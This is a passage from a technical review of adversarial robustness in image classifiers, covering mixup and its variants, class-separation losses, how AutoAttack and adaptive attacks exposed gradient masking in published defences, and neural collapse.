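| 6 | 18 | 0.2% | 0.12 |

With the centres 2 apart, half of the even blends land among the typical examples of class A. If the network gives such a blend a 99% probability of being A, its loss (the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true proportions) is 1.61, compared with zero for the correct answer of 50:50. But answering 50:50 there would raise the loss on blends that are almost entirely A. To lower both losses, the network has to raise Fisher's criterion, which it can't do just by scaling up its features.

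In the image experiments, between-class learning modestly improved both class separation and accuracy. Tokozume and colleagues trained an 11-layer network on CIFAR-10 and computed Fisher's criterion for every pair of classes, along the direction that best separates them. The average rose from 1.76 with ordinary training to 1.97 with between-class learning, and the test error fell from 6.07% to 5.40%. An improved blending method, which first subtracts each image's mean brightness, lowered the error to 5.22%. Using that method but labeling each blend only with the class of its larger component gave an error of 6.35%, worse than with no blending. Blending only images of the same class gave 5.98%. Most of the gain therefore came from learning the proportions of different classes, and little from the greater variety of training images.

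### A third class in the way

Tokozume and colleagues also argue that a blend of classes A and B should not land in the region of a third class C. In one example, a sound network with ordinary training labelled a blend of a dog bark and rain as a crying baby whenever the bark made up between 45% and 80% of it. They attribute this to the region for crying babies lying between the other two. Between-class learning penalises such errors because any probability assigned to C is taken from A and B.

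If a classifier picks the nearest class centre, blends of classes A and B can enter the region of a third class C only if the triangle formed by the three centres has an angle greater than 90° at C. For example, if the centres of A, C and B lie on a line at 0, 3 and 6, an even blend of A and B lands exactly on C. If they instead form an equilateral triangle with sides of 6, the even blend is 3 from A and B but 5.2 from C. The fixed-centre losses arrange the centres in a regular simplex, where all of these angles are 60°.

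Between-class learning seems to move a network toward such an arrangement, although the method does not specify one. The average logits for the wrong classes were nearly equal and mostly negative after between-class learning, whereas after ordinary training they varied widely and some were positive.

### Mixup and its variants

*mixup* (2017) introduced almost the same method independently, and its name has stuck. It blends both the inputs and the label vectors:

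$$\tilde x = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)y_2$$

Mixup picks the two examples at random, so they may share a class, and draws $\lambda$ from a $\text{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha)$ distribution. With $\alpha = 1$, every mixing ratio is equally likely. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, nearly every blend comes almost entirely from one example, and mixup reduces to ordinary training.

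*Manifold Mixup* (2018) blends hidden features instead of inputs. At each training step, it picks a random layer from a fixed set, runs two batches of examples up to that layer, blends their features and labels, and runs the blended features through the remaining layers. Training also updates the layers below the blend, so they can learn features that blend well. Tokozume and colleagues had less success when they always blended at the same layer. Blending after the second pooling layer raised the CIFAR-10 error to 6.52%.

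CutMix, another variant, pastes a rectangle from one image into the other and mixes the labels in proportion to the area.

RegMixup keeps the ordinary loss on real images and adds the mixup loss to it:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, y) + \eta\, \mathrm{CE}(\tilde x, \tilde y)$$

Usually $\eta = 1$. Adding the loss on real images changes which blends work best. When Pinto and colleagues tuned plain mixup for accuracy on CIFAR-10, the best value was $\alpha = 0.3$, which makes most blends almost entirely one image. With the added loss, the best value was 20, which gives ratios with a standard deviation of only 0.08 around one half. With plain mixup on ImageNet, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 20 lowered validation accuracy from 77.1% to 71.5%, probably because the network then rarely trains on anything resembling a real image.

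*SAMix* (2025), a method for networks that learn a series of tasks, places class centres on a sphere and gives each blend of two classes a target between their centres.

### Whether the classes move apart

Pinto and colleagues also measured Fisher's criterion on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The criterion fell for every network as the corruption grew stronger, but it was usually highest for RegMixup. They plot the results without printing the values. These measurements are more informative about robustness than measurements on clean images because they show that the classes stay apart when the inputs change, at least when the changes are not optimised to cause errors.

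Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect for plain mixup in face recognition. In *Confidently Wrong*, they trained networks to recognise 530 people and measured the cosine distances between feature vectors.

| Training | Distance within a person | Distance between people | Error in proportions of blends | Probability on the two people in a blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.10 | 0.48 | 2.23 | 0.68 |
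| Label smoothing | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Mixup | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

Label smoothing, which softens the labels without blending any images, gave the tightest and most widely separated classes. Mixup made the classes looser and closer together than ordinary training did, yet the mixup network was the best at predicting the proportions of a blend. A network can therefore learn the proportions without raising Fisher's criterion. The argument for between-class learning depends on blends staying on the line between two classes, and on the classes initially overlapping enough for blends to land inside them. Perhaps neither condition held here, since the networks started from ImageNet weights and images of different people were already nearly five times as far apart as images of the same person.

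### When mixing does harm

A blend can coincide with a real example that has a different label. If class A has examples at 0 and 2 and class B has one at 1, an even blend of the two A examples is identical to the B example but carries the label A. In the crying baby example, by contrast, the network was wrong about a correctly labeled blend. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, call these label conflicts manifold intrusion. Their method, AdaMixUp, trains an additional network to choose blends that avoid them. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) instead avoids blending examples that are far apart, because the path between distant examples of one class may leave the class.

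Intrusion seems rare for images. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) reports how far blends of CIFAR-100 images lie from the nearest example of any third class in feature space. The average distance hardly varied between five mixing methods (0.45 to 0.47), which the paper attributes to real images occupying so little of the space that blends nearly always fall in empty regions. For text, by contrast, *inversedMixup* (2026) reports widespread conflicts between label and meaning at every mixing ratio. The paper describes turning blended text features back into sentences and checking by hand what they meant. Some sentences belonged wholly to one of the two original classes and others to neither. Relabeling the sentences with a language model improved the classifiers trained on them.

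*Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) reports that mixup can also harm a network that trains for too long. According to the summary in *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024), this happens because blended labels are partly noise, and a network learns the useful patterns first and the noise later.

Mixup makes a network less confident about all images, including unmixed ones. Pinto and colleagues tested whether a CIFAR-10 network's confidence could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. Given one image of each kind, an ordinary network was more confident about the CIFAR-10 image 96.0% of the time, compared with 87.5% for mixup and 96.7% for RegMixup. Zhang, Lan and colleagues cite as an advantage of mixup that average confidence on strangers' faces fell from 0.42 to 0.27, but this helps to reject strangers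 only if confidence on known faces falls less.

### What the theory covers

The main theoretical case that mixup makes networks robust comes from Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* They treat a blend as a training image $x$ plus a step toward another training image $x'$. For short steps, the mixup loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus several penalties. For two classes, with $f$ as the gap between the logits, one of these penalties grows with

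$$\nabla f(x)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\!\left[(x'-x)(x'-x)^\top\right] \nabla f(x)$$

Training on mixtures of two classes penalises how fast the output changes with the input, which none of the separation losses do. But the penalty in each direction depends on how much the training images differ in that direction. If they typically differ by 1 in one direction and by 0.01 in another, the penalty for the same slope is 10,000 times smaller in the second, and an attacker can still perturb images in that direction.

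Zhang, Deng and colleagues then prove that the approximate mixup loss is an upper bound on the approximate loss under an $\ell_2$ attack of a certain size. The proof covers two-class ReLU networks that have no additive constants and make no errors on the training set. For each image, the size of the attack is at most

$$c\,\|x\|\,|\cos(\nabla f(x), x)|$$

where $c$ depends on the distribution of $\lambda$. It is 1/3 if all ratios are equally likely and always below 1/2 for the usual Beta distributions.

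Rewriting this expression shows how little it promises. In such a network $f(x) = \nabla f(x)^\top x$, so the attack size equals

$$c\,\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}$$

The fraction is Elsayed and colleagues' estimate of the input margin, so the theorem covers only attacks less than half that size. For a linear classifier the estimate is exact, and attacks this small can't flip any label, with or without mixup. The theorem therefore limits how much the loss can rise inside the existing margin, but it doesn't show that mixup widens the margin. Zhang, Deng and colleagues claim robustness only to small attacks, typically single-step ones, and leave iterative attacks such as PGD to future work.

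*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a small example of the difference. The inputs are −1 and 1, and the positive class makes up a quarter of the examples at −1 and three quarters of those at 1. Ordinary logistic regression fits a slope of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ and predicts a probability of 0.634 at 0.5. When the two inputs are blended, the average label rises linearly between them and is 0.625 at 0.5. The paper proves that the gradient of the mixup loss with respect to the slope is positive at the ordinary solution, so mixup fits a flatter curve. The boundary stays at 0 by symmetry, so an attacker must still change an input by the same amount to flip the prediction.

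### Robustness to blends and corruptions

A classifier can recover the proportions of every blend exactly and still be vulnerable to small changes in its input. In the two-by-two version of the line images of Fawzi and colleagues, with $a = 0.05$ and a line of brightness 1, the pixels of every vertical image add up to 2.2 and those of every horizontal image to 1.8. The pixels of a blend with a share $r$ of a vertical image add up to $1.8 + 0.4r$, so the sum determines $r$ exactly. The sum doesn't vary within a class, so Fisher's criterion is infinite for this feature. But darkening each pixel of a vertical image by slightly more than 0.05 flips the classifier's label.

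Corruptions such as blur, noise and fog change an image more than most attacks do, but they are not designed to fool the classifier. Pinto and colleagues found that mixing two classes does help against corruptions when training a WideResNet-28-10. CIFAR-10.2 in the table is a newly collected test set of uncorrupted images.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C (corrupted) | CIFAR-10.2 (new images) | CIFAR-100-C (corrupted) |
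|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 76.6% | 84.8% | 52.5% |
| Mixup | 97.0% | 81.7% | 86.6% | 57.0% |
| RegMixup | 97.5% | 83.1% | 88.1% | 59.4% |
| CutMix | 96.7% | 71.4% | 87.1% | 46.6% |
| AugMix | 96.4% | 90.0% | 85.9% | 68.2% |

CutMix also trains on two classes at once, but it made the networks worse on corrupted images, so the benefit depends on how the images are combined. AugMix never mixes classes. It distorts each image at random and trains the network to make consistent predictions, and it has by far the best results on corruptions. Pinto and colleagues suspect that its distortions resemble the artificial corruptions in the test, since its advantage disappears on the new images. Still, training on distortions similar to the corruptions protects against them better than separating the classes by training on blends.

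### Robustness to attacks

The simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies the whole allowed perturbation in one step. On the SVHN dataset of house numbers, Zhang, Deng and colleagues found that classifiers trained with mixup were much more accurate under FGSM than those trained ordinarily. Like Elsayed and colleagues' single-step result on ImageNet, this result is only weak evidence of a larger input margin.

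Harris, Marcu and colleagues (2020) compared mixup, CutMix and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 under several attacks in *FMix*. Mixup did better than the others against uniform noise and against DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps toward the nearest boundary as estimated from the network's gradients. They suggest that these attacks produce images similar to the blends that mixup trains on. But when they counted an image as robust only if every attack on it failed, mixup gave no general improvement.

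Results with AutoAttack are clearer, at least for face recognition. Zhang, Lan and colleagues mainly studied a different threat, the reconstruction of training faces from a network, and found that mixup cut one attack's success rate from 85.9% to 10.9%. They also measured how much mixup reduced robustness to small perturbations. Each cell in the table shows accuracy after ordinary training, then after mixup.

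| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, budget 0.0005 | AutoAttack, budget 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | 96.4% → 94.6% | 84.7% → 75.6% | 5.6% → 0% |
| FaceScrub, DenseNet-121 | 97.1% → 97.8% | 94.5% → 85.8% | 26.0% → 0% |
| CelebA, ResNet-152 | 91.8% → 87.7% | 70.7% → 58.9% | 3.7% → 0% |
| CelebA, DenseNet-121 | 89.9% → 89.3% | 84.3% → 73.7% | 18.7% → 0% |

Mixup made every network less robust, including the one whose clean accuracy it improved. None of the mixup networks kept any accuracy at the larger of these $\ell_\infty$ budgets, which is less than a tenth of the usual 8/255. In the FaceScrub ResNet-152, mixup had also brought the classes closer together, so separation and robustness both fell, as Mustafa and colleagues would predict. But mixup changes much else about a network, and Zhang, Lan and colleagues did not attack the label-smoothing network,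 whose classes were the furthest apart.

In *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, Xu and Ghamisi (2022) use mixed images to attack, rather than train, classifiers of satellite and aerial images, without access to the classifiers' weights. They average ten images from different categories, then alter the target image so that its features in an early layer of a substitute network resemble those of the average. A second term in the attack raises the ordinary loss. Sabour and colleagues had matched the features of a single guide image, whereas an average of many categories can serve as the guide for any target. The altered images fooled most of the other networks tested, which Xu and Ghamisi attribute to early layers being similar across architectures.

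*SHIELD* (2025) introduces Interval MixUp, which replaces each training image with a box containing every image an attacker could produce within a given $\ell_\infty$ distance. It blends two such boxes and trains on the result, weighting the losses for the two labels by the mixing ratio. This is meant to keep the decision boundary away from whole boxes rather than just single images. Unlike plain mixup, it constrains the network in every direction an attacker could take. However, the bounds it computes can be loose enough to considerably understate the network's real robustness.

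## How the separation losses fared under stronger attacks

Mustafa and colleagues tested the prototype conformity loss by attacking a CIFAR-10 network with ten steps of PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03, roughly the usual 8/255. Without adversarial training, the network still classified 27.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 0.01% for the same architecture trained with plain cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 25.9% and 0.17%. In 2020, stronger attacks cut the accuracy of a network trained with this loss to 0.28%, and that of a Max-Mahalanobis network to zero, so the earlier results are not good evidence that increasing distance in feature space also increases distance in input space.

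### The original results

In the extended paper, Mustafa and colleagues ran the same test on other separation losses, applying each at several layers of a ResNet-110. The table shows accuracy under FGSM (one gradient step) and PGD (ten steps) at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, one step | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, one step | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 21.4% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 0.2% |
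| Centre | 27.4% | 6.9% | 17.8% | 6.1% |
| Contrastive | 59.3% | 24.5% | 21.9% | 9.0% |
| Triplet | 63.9% | 25.5% | 24.3% | 9.1% |
| Prototype conformity | 67.7% | 27.2% | 56.9% | 25.9% |

The losses that push classes apart did far better on CIFAR-10 than centre loss, which only pulls features towards their own class centre. Applying the prototype conformity loss to more layers also seemed to help. Accuracy under PGD was 13.6% with the loss on the last feature layer alone, 20.7% with two layers and 27.2% with three. Even on these figures, though, the loss did worse than adversarial training. At a perturbation budget of 0.02, it kept 39.3% accuracy under PGD, against 48.5% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

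Pang and colleagues reported similar numbers for the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, which pulls features toward fixed, equally spaced centres. They attacked a ResNet-32 with 50 steps of PGD at 8/255, using both untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as a success, and targeted attacks, where only a particular wrong label does. The network kept 24.8% accuracy under the untargeted attack and 26.6% under the targeted one. A network trained with cross-entropy kept 3.6% and at most 1%, and one trained with ordinary centre loss did hardly better. With centres in random directions, accuracy was 18.4% and 20.9%, so most of the apparent gain came from compact classes and only a little from the optimal spacing.

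Both groups tried to rule out gradient masking, which could produce such results. Mustafa and colleagues attacked the sum of cross-entropy and their own loss, which gives the attacker access to the learned class centres, and accuracy barely changed (27.09%). They also tested adversarial images transferred from a different network, a VGG-19, and accuracy on these was 76.4%. A model with masked gradients often resists attacks that use its own gradients better than attacks that don't, but this model resisted the transferred images better. Pang and colleagues replaced cross-entropy in their attacks with losses based on the distances to the centres, and added an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone.

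### The independent tests

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on networks from both groups. The last column of the table shows an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues for comparison. All figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Attack | Prototype conformity | Max-Mahalanobis centre | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.16% | 93.52% | 87.14% |
| Figure credited to the original paper | 32.32% | 31.4% | 47.04% |
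| Automatic PGD on cross-entropy | 8.16% | 89.48% | 44.75% |
| Automatic PGD on a scale-free loss, nine targets | 1.13% | 0.00% | 44.28% |
| FAB (smallest change) | 0.71% | 0.00% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack (random search) | 33.91% | 35.82% | 53.10% |
| All four combined | 0.28% | 0.00% | 44.04% |

Under attack, the first network correctly classified 28 of 10,000 test images, and the second classified none correctly. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack fell three points from its original figure. Its accuracy differed by at most half a point across the three gradient-based attacks, whereas the Max-Mahalanobis network's ranged from 0% to 89%.

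Both groups also trained versions with adversarial training, so it matters which variants were tested. Croce and Hein tested the Max-Mahalanobis loss both ways, and the 0.00% belongs to the ResNet-110 without adversarial training. They don't name the variant for the prototype conformity loss, but it was very probably also trained without adversarial training. Its clean accuracy is close to the 89.55% that Mustafa and colleagues list on their code page for the loss alone, along with 31.10% under PGD. The adversarially trained versions in the paper have clean accuracies above 91% and keep 42.5% or 46.7% under PGD. The 32.32% matches none of these numbers exactly, but Croce and Hein (2020) warn in *AutoAttack*, the page for their code, that the reported figures may come from other models with the same defence or from part of the test set. A difference of a few points in the starting figure hardly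 matters when the final figure is 0.28%.

A second team broke the Max-Mahalanobis loss. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) designed an attack by hand for each of thirteen published defences. They chose this loss to represent defences that replace cross-entropy in training, expecting it to be a strong candidate because it improved on an earlier version. Their attack reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to below 0.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

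### How widely spaced logits stop an attack

An attack on cross-entropy had very little effect on the Max-Mahalanobis network, leaving its accuracy at 89.48%. The attack was weak because of the network's logits. Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest was typically near 0 and all the others near −200. These values are close to what the spacing of the class centres implies. The network uses the negative squared distance to each centre as its logit, and its ten centres, each of length 10, are 14.9 apart. An image whose features sit exactly on their own centre therefore has a logit of 0 for its own class and $-14.9^2 \approx -222$ for every other.

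The gradient that PGD follows is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

With a gap of 200, each wrong class has a probability of $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$. Most networks use single-precision arithmetic, which can't represent a positive number below about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds every $p_i$ to 0 and $p_y$ to 1. The gradient is then exactly zero, which is the masking described at the start. Because PGD uses only the gradient's sign, it could still have worked with a tiny gradient, but not with one that is exactly zero.

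The logits themselves still have perfectly good slopes. It is only the softmax that hides them, so an attacker can leave it out and raise the gap between the best wrong logit and the true one:

$$-z_y + \max_{i \ne y} z_i$$

No probability appears in the gradient of this loss, so it does not vanish when the classifier is confident. Croce and Hein also wanted a loss whose value stays the same when someone multiplies all the logits by a constant. Their difference of logits ratio divides the gap by another gap:

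$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 0, −200 and −210, and the first class is the true one, the ratio is $-200/210 = -0.95$. Dividing all three logits by 100 doesn't change the ratio, but the cross-entropy, which the computer had rounded to zero, rises to 0.23. The ratio is positive exactly when a wrong class has the largest logit.

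On this network, the attack worked almost as well without dividing the logit gap. Croce and Hein compared losses using 100 steps of ordinary PGD with five restarts. With a step size of a quarter of the budget, accuracy was 85.73% when the attack used cross-entropy, 0.54% when it used the plain logit gap and 0.47% when it used the ratio. The plain gap changes with the scale of the logits, but avoiding the softmax was enough for the attack to succeed.

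Tramèr and colleagues started with a cross-entropy attack that left 24% accuracy, far below the 89.48% that Croce and Hein reported. The logits reminded them of defensive distillation, which attackers had broken by dividing the logits by a large constant. Doing the same here lowered accuracy only to 18%, so vanishing gradients explain only a small part of the false robustness in their setting.

### Attacks that moved features the wrong way

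What finally worked for Tramèr and colleagues was to minimise the distance to another class's centre,

$$\|h(x) - \mu_i\|^2$$

and to repeat this for every wrong class $i$. This is nearly the attack of Sabour and colleagues, with a class centre in place of the guide image's features. The classifier returns the nearest centre, so an attacker who gets close enough to the wrong one has succeeded.

Contrary to what Tramèr and colleagues write, the original paper did contain attacks adapted to the defence. Pang and colleagues devote a subsection to them. Their targeted attack minimises the same distance as Tramèr and colleagues' attack, up to a factor of one half, and their untargeted attack maximises the distance from the image's own centre. Yet Pang and colleagues reported 26.6% and 24.8%.

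The untargeted attack is flawed because moving away from one centre does not necessarily mean moving toward another. In a 64-feature network with ten classes, more than fifty features are zero in every centre. If the attacker moves the feature vector by 20 along one of these, the squared distance to every centre grows by the same amount and the label does not change. The starting direction is also poor, because the gradient of this loss points from the centre to the image's features. The more closely training has gathered the features around their centre, the less that direction has to do with any other class.

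Pang and colleagues list a second untargeted loss in their appendix, the distance to the nearest wrong centre minus the distance to the right one. This equals the logit gap up to a constant factor. Croce and Hein's attack on the logit gap left 0.54% accuracy with the same step size of 2/255, though on a deeper network and with more steps and restarts.

The targeted attack had no such flaw in its loss, so the number of targets is the most likely explanation for its weakness. If 26.6% of images resist an attack that tries one target each, and nine such attempts were independent, fewer than one image in 100,000 would resist them all. The attempts aren't independent, since some images are harder to attack than others, but trying every class should still lower accuracy a lot. Accuracy also depended heavily on the attack in Pang and colleagues' own table, where their fixed-centre network of 2018,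 which kept the softmax, had 16.5% accuracy under ten untargeted steps and at most 1% under ten targeted ones.

### The prototype conformity loss failed for other reasons

Cross-entropy gradients did not vanish in Mustafa and colleagues' network. Croce and Hein's automatic PGD on cross-entropy already brought it to 8.16%, and changing the loss made little difference. With 100 steps, five restarts and various fixed step sizes, they measured the following accuracies:

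| Loss the attack raises | Steps of $\epsilon/10$ | Steps of $\epsilon/4$ | Steps of $2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% |
| Logit gap | 18.27% | 14.75% | 4.42% |
| Difference of logits ratio | 22.16% | 17.10% | 4.90% |

The scale-free ratio was the weakest of the three here. Step size mattered much more, and the best step was as wide as the whole permitted range. On most adversarially trained networks in the comparison, steps that large made the attack slightly worse. Croce and Hein found that large steps also worked best against several other defences, and they suspect that those defences deform the loss surface until following its slope no longer helps. PGD with huge steps then works as a kind of informed random search. This is still gradient masking in the broad sense, but it is caused by a bumpy surface rather than a flat one.

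The original attack was also too short to cover the whole budget. In the first paper, PGD started from a random point within the budget and took ten steps of $\epsilon/10$, so no pixel could move more than $\epsilon$. A pixel that started with a perturbation of $-\epsilon/2$ would have needed fifteen steps to reach $+\epsilon$. The extended paper gives a step size of $\epsilon/4$, which would be enough to cross the range, but it reports the same 27.2%, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong.

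Adding the prototype conformity loss to the attack couldn't have helped much. The earlier expansion of that loss showed that its gradient pushes a feature vector from its own centre toward the average of the other centres. If ten centres of length 10 form a regular simplex, a vector starting at its own centre reaches a boundary after 7.45 when it moves straight toward one other centre, but only after 10 when it moves toward the average of the other nine. The learned centres need not form a simplex, but the path toward the average is longer than necessary in any arrangement where the other centres lie in different directions.

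### Why the checks for gradient masking passed

Mustafa and colleagues relied on three signs that a model is not masking its gradients: iterative attacks succeed more often than single-step ones, attacks with access to the weights succeed more often than those without, and accuracy falls to zero as the perturbation budget grows. Their network showed all three and was still almost completely vulnerable. These checks can expose gradient masking, but passing them rules out only the cruder kinds. Since accuracy fell from 67.7% after one attack step to 27.2% after ten, they could also have tried a hundred.

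The transferred images were a particularly weak test. The network kept 76.4% accuracy on them, while the version that Croce and Hein tested kept about 34% under Square Attack, which also works without the weights but queries the network itself. The transferred images exploit weaknesses of the VGG-19 they were made on, and a network with a different architecture and an unusual loss may not share those weaknesses.

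Pang and colleagues tested more carefully, running PGD for 100 and 200 steps, and found no further drop in accuracy after 50. As their gradient-free attack averaged over more samples, accuracy fell from 57% to 41% and then 37%, close to the 36% under ten-step PGD. They took this agreement as a sign of real robustness. But if the gradient of the attack's loss points in the wrong direction, taking more steps doesn't help, and neither does estimating that gradient numerically. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 35.82%, so three quite different methods all stopped at about the same level, even though nearly every image had an adversarial example within the perturbation budget.

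The re-tests also cast doubt on the rankings in the original papers. If a weak attack leaves one network with 27% accuracy and another with 7%, but a strong attack would leave both with almost none, the difference measures how much more one loss hinders the weak attack than the other does. Croce and Hein did not test the centre, contrastive or triplet networks, so the first table does not show which of these losses, if any, made a network more robust.

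### How far the features moved

Pang and colleagues also ran Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change to an input, measured in Euclidean distance, that causes a misclassification. The average size of these changes is an upper estimate of the average input margin, since a better attack could find smaller ones.

| Training | Average smallest change found |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.07 |
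| Centre loss | 0.07 |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | 0.17 |
| Adversarial training with cross-entropy | 0.63 |

The loss may have more than doubled the input margin, which was very small to begin with. This is the most favourable interpretation, because an attack that works poorly against the defence would also overestimate the margin.

The gain is poor relative to the feature margin. An image whose features sit on their centre is 7.45 away from the nearest boundary in feature space. If a change of 0.17 to the image moves them to that boundary, the features have moved about 44 times as far as the input. Even the full budget of 0.031 allows a Euclidean change of at most 1.72, so any successful attack on such an image must move the features at least 4.3 times as far as the input. The centres were as far apart as intended, but the network remained sensitive enough to input changes for an attacker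 to move features across the boundary.

### A related defence on MNIST

Croce and Hein found the largest drop in a network by Taghanaki and colleagues, whose robust accuracy on MNIST fell from a reported 64.25% to 0.00% at a perturbation budget of 0.3. Croce and Hein had to retrain the network from the released code. This defence is related to the methods above, but it passes features through a kernel-based mapping inside the network instead of adding a separation loss.

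This network failed in a similar way to the Max-Mahalanobis network. PGD on cross-entropy reduced its accuracy to about 20%, while PGD on the logit gap reduced it to zero at every step size tested. This is consistent with a saturated softmax, but confirming that would require the logit values. Unlike the Max-Mahalanobis network, it also fell to 0.00% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The original 64.25% therefore seems to reflect a weak test more than a weakness that was hard to find.

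### Replies and later defences

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the researchers behind all thirteen defences before publishing. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked. One, which the paper's introduction doesn't name, didn't answer. Mustafa and colleagues' extended paper, from the same year as AutoAttack, repeats the 27.2% figure and the argument against gradient masking but doesn't discuss AutoAttack's result.

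Tramèr and colleagues note that some version of a broken technique may still improve robustness, but that anyone claiming this must demonstrate it against a strong attack designed for that version. The orthogonal centres of Xu and colleagues and the Gaussian simplex loss of Ali and colleagues came later, so the 2020 tests provide no direct evidence about them. The Gaussian simplex loss still needs to be tested with that care. It sets a target feature value of 70 for the true class and 0 for every other class, and these features decide the label. An attack that applied a softmax to them would start from wrong-class probabilities of $e^{-70}$, about $4 \times 10^{-31}$. The computer can still represent that number, but it would round the true class's probability to 1 and lose half of the gradient.

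According to its project description on Ecosyste.ms, the public benchmark RobustBench now accepts only defences whose gradients with respect to the input are generally nonzero, because defences without them often only make gradient-based attacks harder. It also invites attacks designed for a particular defence, because a network may resist AutoAttack but not other attacks.

A network trained with a penalty instead of adversarial examples can keep most of its reported robustness under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein tested two networks by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who penalise the curvature of the loss, meaning how abruptly its slope changes, around each training image. Accuracy under attack fell from a reported 41.4% to 38.5% for the larger network and from 36.3% to 33.7% for the smaller. The penalty acts on how the network responds to small changes in the input, not on the distance between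 classes.

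## Why fully separated classes can still be confused

The networks that failed under AutoAttack may not have separated their classes completely, so their failures don't rule out the overlap argument. Ordinary training provides a stricter test. If a network with enough capacity keeps training long after it has stopped making mistakes on its training images, the features of each class shrink almost to a single point, and these points move as far apart as they can. This effect, called neural collapse, leaves almost no overlap among the unperturbed training features, even without a separation loss. If overlap is what makes classifiers fragile, a collapsed network should be hard to fool, at least on its own training images.

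### The four properties of a collapsed network

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven image datasets for 300 or 350 epochs. They studied the terminal phase of training, which begins when the network labels practically all its training images correctly. Cross-entropy can still fall after this point, so the features keep moving.

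Let $h_{i,c}$ be the features of the $i$-th training image of class $c$, $\mu_c$ the mean of that class, $\mu_G$ the mean over all classes and $C$ the number of classes. As training continues, four things happen together:

1. The features of each class shrink to their mean, $h_{i,c} \to \mu_c$.
2. The class means form a regular simplex around $\mu_G$, the arrangement that some separation losses fix in advance. The vectors $\mu_c - \mu_G$ approach equal length, and the cosine between any two of them approaches $-1/(C-1)$.
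3. The final layer lines up with the means, so that each weight vector $w_c$ becomes proportional to $\mu_c - \mu_G$.
4. The network turns into a nearest-centre classifier, which returns the class whose mean is closest to the feature vector.

The fourth property follows from the second and third. As in Pang and colleagues' 2018 network, the squared terms cancel when the vectors $\mu_c - \mu_G$ have equal lengths, so the nearest mean is the one whose $\mu_c - \mu_G$ has the largest inner product with $h - \mu_G$. A final layer aligned with the means therefore chooses the class with the nearest mean, given suitable constants $b_c$. Papyan and colleagues prove that if the final layer is optimal for its features, the first two properties imply the other two.

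They measure the first property by the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them, which is roughly the inverse of Fisher's criterion. Complete collapse, meaning no spread within classes, would make Fisher's criterion infinite.

Not every network reaches full neural collapse. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) studies the different shapes that features collapse to when the feature space has too few dimensions for a simplex. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that the training algorithm also affects whether collapse emerges. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports no strong evidence of collapse within the standard number of training steps for a ResNet-50 on two image datasets or a BERT language model on two text datasets. Full collapse is therefore a good case for testing the overlap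 argument, even though it describes many classifiers in use poorly.

### The claim that collapse brings robustness

Papyan and colleagues list "better robustness" among the benefits of collapse. Their theoretical reason is that the weight matrix of a simplex-shaped final layer has equal nonzero singular values, so it doesn't amplify noise much more in some directions than in others. This argument covers only the step from features to logits. An attacker's change to the image first passes through the feature extractor, and the argument gives no bound on how much the extractor magnifies it.

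They also measured robustness by running the DeepFool attack on 100 test images for each of the 21 combinations of dataset and architecture. They divided the length of the change needed to alter the classifier's prediction by the length of the image. Between the first epoch without training errors and the last epoch, this ratio rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452. Since the mean is almost ten times the median, a few combinations must account for most of the gain. DeepFool gives only an upper estimate of the input margin.

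Mickisch and colleagues found the opposite trend on three of the same datasets, with the average input margin shrinking after the first epoch. The two teams may have studied different stages of training, since the gains Papyan and colleagues report start only once the training errors are gone. Even if a network becomes harder to fool during the terminal phase, it can still be very easy to fool at the end.

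Later theory does not settle whether collapse gives a wide input margin. Many proofs that collapse minimises the training loss use an "unconstrained features" model, which treats the feature vectors as free variables and leaves out the images, so it can't describe what happens when an image changes. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) covers actual deep architectures, but minimising the training loss is still not the same as having a wide input margin.

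### Attacks carry features from one centre to another

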